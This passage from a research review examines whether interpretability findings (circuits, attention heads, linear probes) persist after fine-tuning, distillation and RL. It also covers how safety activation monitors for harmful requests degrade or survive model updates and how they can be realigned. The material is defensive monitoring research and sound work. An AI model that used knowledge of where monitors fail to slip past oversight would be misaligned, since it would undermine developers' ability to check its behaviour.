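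Chen and colleagues then tested the common practice of finding the circuit for a task and training only its components. On arithmetic, training the circuit's 800 components worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training 800 random components. Choosing components from the circuit of a model that had already finished training gave clearly better results. This suggests that the original circuit was a poor guide because the circuit changed during training. However, arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level in the first comparison, so that experiment tests whether training preserves a skill more than whether it teaches one.

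A task the model does badly may be a better test of how much fine-tuning changes its internals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two other models on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models had done poorly. They used EAP-IG to rank the connections in each model and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Most components stayed in the circuit after fine-tuning, but the connections among them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They argue that earlier studies found little change because they chose tasks the base model could already do.

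Part of that gap between components and connections follows from the definitions, since a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. But many connections can still change while the list of heads stays the same. The changes also became smaller as training went on, so a circuit found late in training is probably more reliable than one found early.

### Noise and different definitions

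The circuit found can also differ when the model hasn't changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama's instruction-tuned version. They repeated the search on 100 resamples of the same data, and also tried rewording the prompts and changing the method's settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. The exact effect of patching a connection already varied a lot between inputs, and fast approximations such as EAP-IG added noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports similar instability in EAP-IG and finds that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits.

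Méloux and colleagues measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 70 have an index of 70/130, or 0.54. If circuits found in the same unchanged model using two samples of data have an index of 0.54, then an index of 0.5 between a base model's circuit and its fine-tuned version's is very little evidence of change.

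Some of the apparent drift in attention in the drift study may also be noise. In experiments on making a model forget a task, the stability scores, which are correlations between rankings from two samples, were 0.75 to 0.78 for attention under ordinary training, compared with 0.88 to 0.96 for the MLPs. The less reliable measurement tends to show the larger distance. Measuring the distance between two samples from the same model would show how much of the drift is noise.

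The studies could disagree even with perfect measurement because they measure different things. Suppose ten connections each have an effect of 1 and keep it, while 1,000 minor connections each change by 0.01. The circuit distance is 10, the same as if only the ten main connections had changed, each losing its entire effect. A list of the ten strongest connections would stay the same in the first case and change completely in the second.

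| Study | Training | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Gupta | Light SFT, DPO or GRPO | The eight most important heads | Seven or eight stay the same |
| *Thinking Sparks!* | SFT, distillation or GRPO for long reasoning | All heads in the circuit | Many heads join, and some leave |
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA on tasks the model does badly | Components and connections | Connections change more |
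| Chen and colleagues | Full SFT, usually on two tasks at once | The effects of all connections | Large drift, mainly in attention |

Most of the conflict is only apparent, because a few strong heads can keep their place while much of the network around them changes. The amount of training probably matters too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the internal vectors that base models and models trained from them produce on the same prompts. After distillation on about 800,000 examples, the cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. In the available RL models it was at least 0.9998, which leaves little room for a circuit to change.

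There may still be a real disagreement about whether training recruits new heads. In *RECAP* (2026), training a vision-language model to return to the image concentrated its attention to the image in fewer of the existing heads and recruited no new ones, while GRPO on the same data produced no comparable shift. Settling this would require applying one definition of a circuit to both light and heavy training on the same task, and including the noise measurement.

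### Probes after an update

A probe can still work after fine-tuning as long as the information reaches it in roughly the same form, even if different attention heads supply it. A linear probe scores the vector $x$ as $w\cdot x+b$, so a change in $x$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect the score.

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a distilled reasoning model. The prompts came from XSTest, whose safe requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees during further training. But the probes' AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

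If rotation were the only cause of loss and both groups had the same spread in every direction, the old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. In the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation seems to lie in directions that don't affect the score. Thirty-eight directions unrelated to safety also rotated by similar amounts. The angle alone is therefore a poor way to tell whether a reading has failed.

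Fixed thresholds held up less well, as a probe can still rank prompts well while flagging far too many of them. On harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from a different collection, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a wider range of probes and got a more worrying result. Duan trained the probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted how often an update lowered their AUROC by at least 0.05. This happened in 43% of cases after LoRA, but in only 2% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Across all updates, probes for private information had drops that large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests.

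The last group also used XSTest, so the two studies agree where they overlap. But stability on that dataset doesn't extend to every property one might want to monitor.

In most of the failures Duan found, the updated model still held the information but encoded it differently. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair, which needs no labels, is to run the same prompts through both models, fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new vectors back towards the old ones, and give the old probe $Ax'$ instead of the new vector $x'$. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Fitting $A$ to deliberately mismatched pairs of old and new vectors made performance much worse.

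### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

The tests above compare a probe's predictions with labels. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) also compares them with the model's own answers, on a problem close to relevance selection. The prompt lists several names, each with a task, then some distracting text, and ends with a question about one name's task. The paper uses a probe to test whether the correct answer can be recovered from the model's vector at the last token.

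During SFT, OLMo-2-7B's failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. DPO and RL then changed little, with 49 and 48 failures. The probe's ranking of answers also came to agree more with the model's own ranking. The information became easier to decode and the model used it more often, but the comparison doesn't show that one caused the other.

During an RL run on code, Olmo-3-7B's recall on a ten-name version of the task fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of a probe showed no trend. This result comes from only five checkpoints of one run, and a related measurement in the same paper does show a decline. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and the score of one frozen at the start fell to 0.714, so about half of the frozen probe's loss remained after refitting. The data behind these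 post-training results are not yet public.

A model can answer wrongly even when its output scores identify the right answer, so a correct probe paired with a wrong answer doesn't show that the information was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose a model scores two options 0 and −2 when the first is correct, and 0 and −1 when the second is. It always chooses the first, although the second score reveals the right answer every time. They also trained classifiers on the final vectors and on the answer scores of a late Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, and found no detectable advantage for the vectors on the model's errors.

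Probe accuracy therefore can't replace checks on a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer uses a probe to check that an assistant has kept track of the relevant line in a long prompt. After an RL stage like the one above, the probe might still find the right line while the assistant acts on it less often, and the developer would see no problem. A frozen probe can also give a false alarm when only the form of the information has changed. Developers need to check the probe against both fresh labels and the model's answers after each round of training.

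### Checking a reading after training

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head in a base model that attends to the one passage, out of ten, that answers a question. The developer then releases a fine-tuned version of the model. The following checks would show whether the head still has the same function. The numbers in the example are invented.

1. **Use the same text in both models, in plain and chat format.** The responses should be identical too. Both formats matter, since the cue experiments in *Many Biases, One Circuit* gave opposite answers about alignment in some models depending on the format. Plain text alone may also understate the change. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give each layer of the original and tuned models the same input and subtract one output from the other. This difference was much smaller, relative to the original layers' output, on ordinary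 web text than on chat-like prompts.

2. **Measure attention with the sinks excluded.** Say that the passage gets 8% of the head's attention before training and the sinks get 80%. The passage then has 8/20, or 40%, of the rest. After training it gets 6% and the sinks 88%, so its share of the rest is 6/12, or 50%. The raw figure fell although the head now favours the passage more. Since the sinks may differ between models and formats, the researcher should leave out the same tokens in every comparison.

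3. **Locate the heads afresh.** The old head may have lost its role to another one, so the researcher repeats the whole search in the tuned model, and does this on several samples of prompts in both models. If two samples from the base model share only six of their top eight heads, then six shared heads across training is no sign of change. Two shared heads would be.

4. **Intervene, with random controls.** The researcher disables the heads found in step 3 and checks whether the answers get worse, then does the same with many random sets of equal size from the same layers. When Gupta and Gupta disabled their eight heads, the signal along the grounding direction fell by 0.638, more than with any of 100 random sets, which averaged 0.141. A task that shouldn't depend on the heads is a useful second control. The questions that count should stay fixed throughout, because in the same study letting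 the intervention change them altered one estimate by a factor of four.

5. **Test across checkpoints.** If the head's behaviour has changed, swapping its attention weights between the two models, as the cue study did for whole layers, shows whether that change affects the answers. Intermediate checkpoints can show when it happened. For a direction, the researcher should try several layers before concluding that it no longer works. In a Llama model trained with DPO, subtracting the grounding direction in layer 15 lowered grounding by 20 points more than a random direction did, but in layer 21 it had no clear effect.

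For a probe, the last step is to compare the old one with one refitted on the new model, using new test prompts, and to compare both with what the model does:

| Old probe | Refitted probe | Model's answers | Likely explanation and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | As good as before | The reading has survived, but the threshold needs checking |
| Worse | Accurate | As good as before | The information has moved, so realign or retrain the probe |
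| Worse | Worse | Any | The probe can't recover the information at this layer, so try others |
| Accurate | Accurate | Worse | The information is available but the answers don't reflect it, so monitor behaviour directly |
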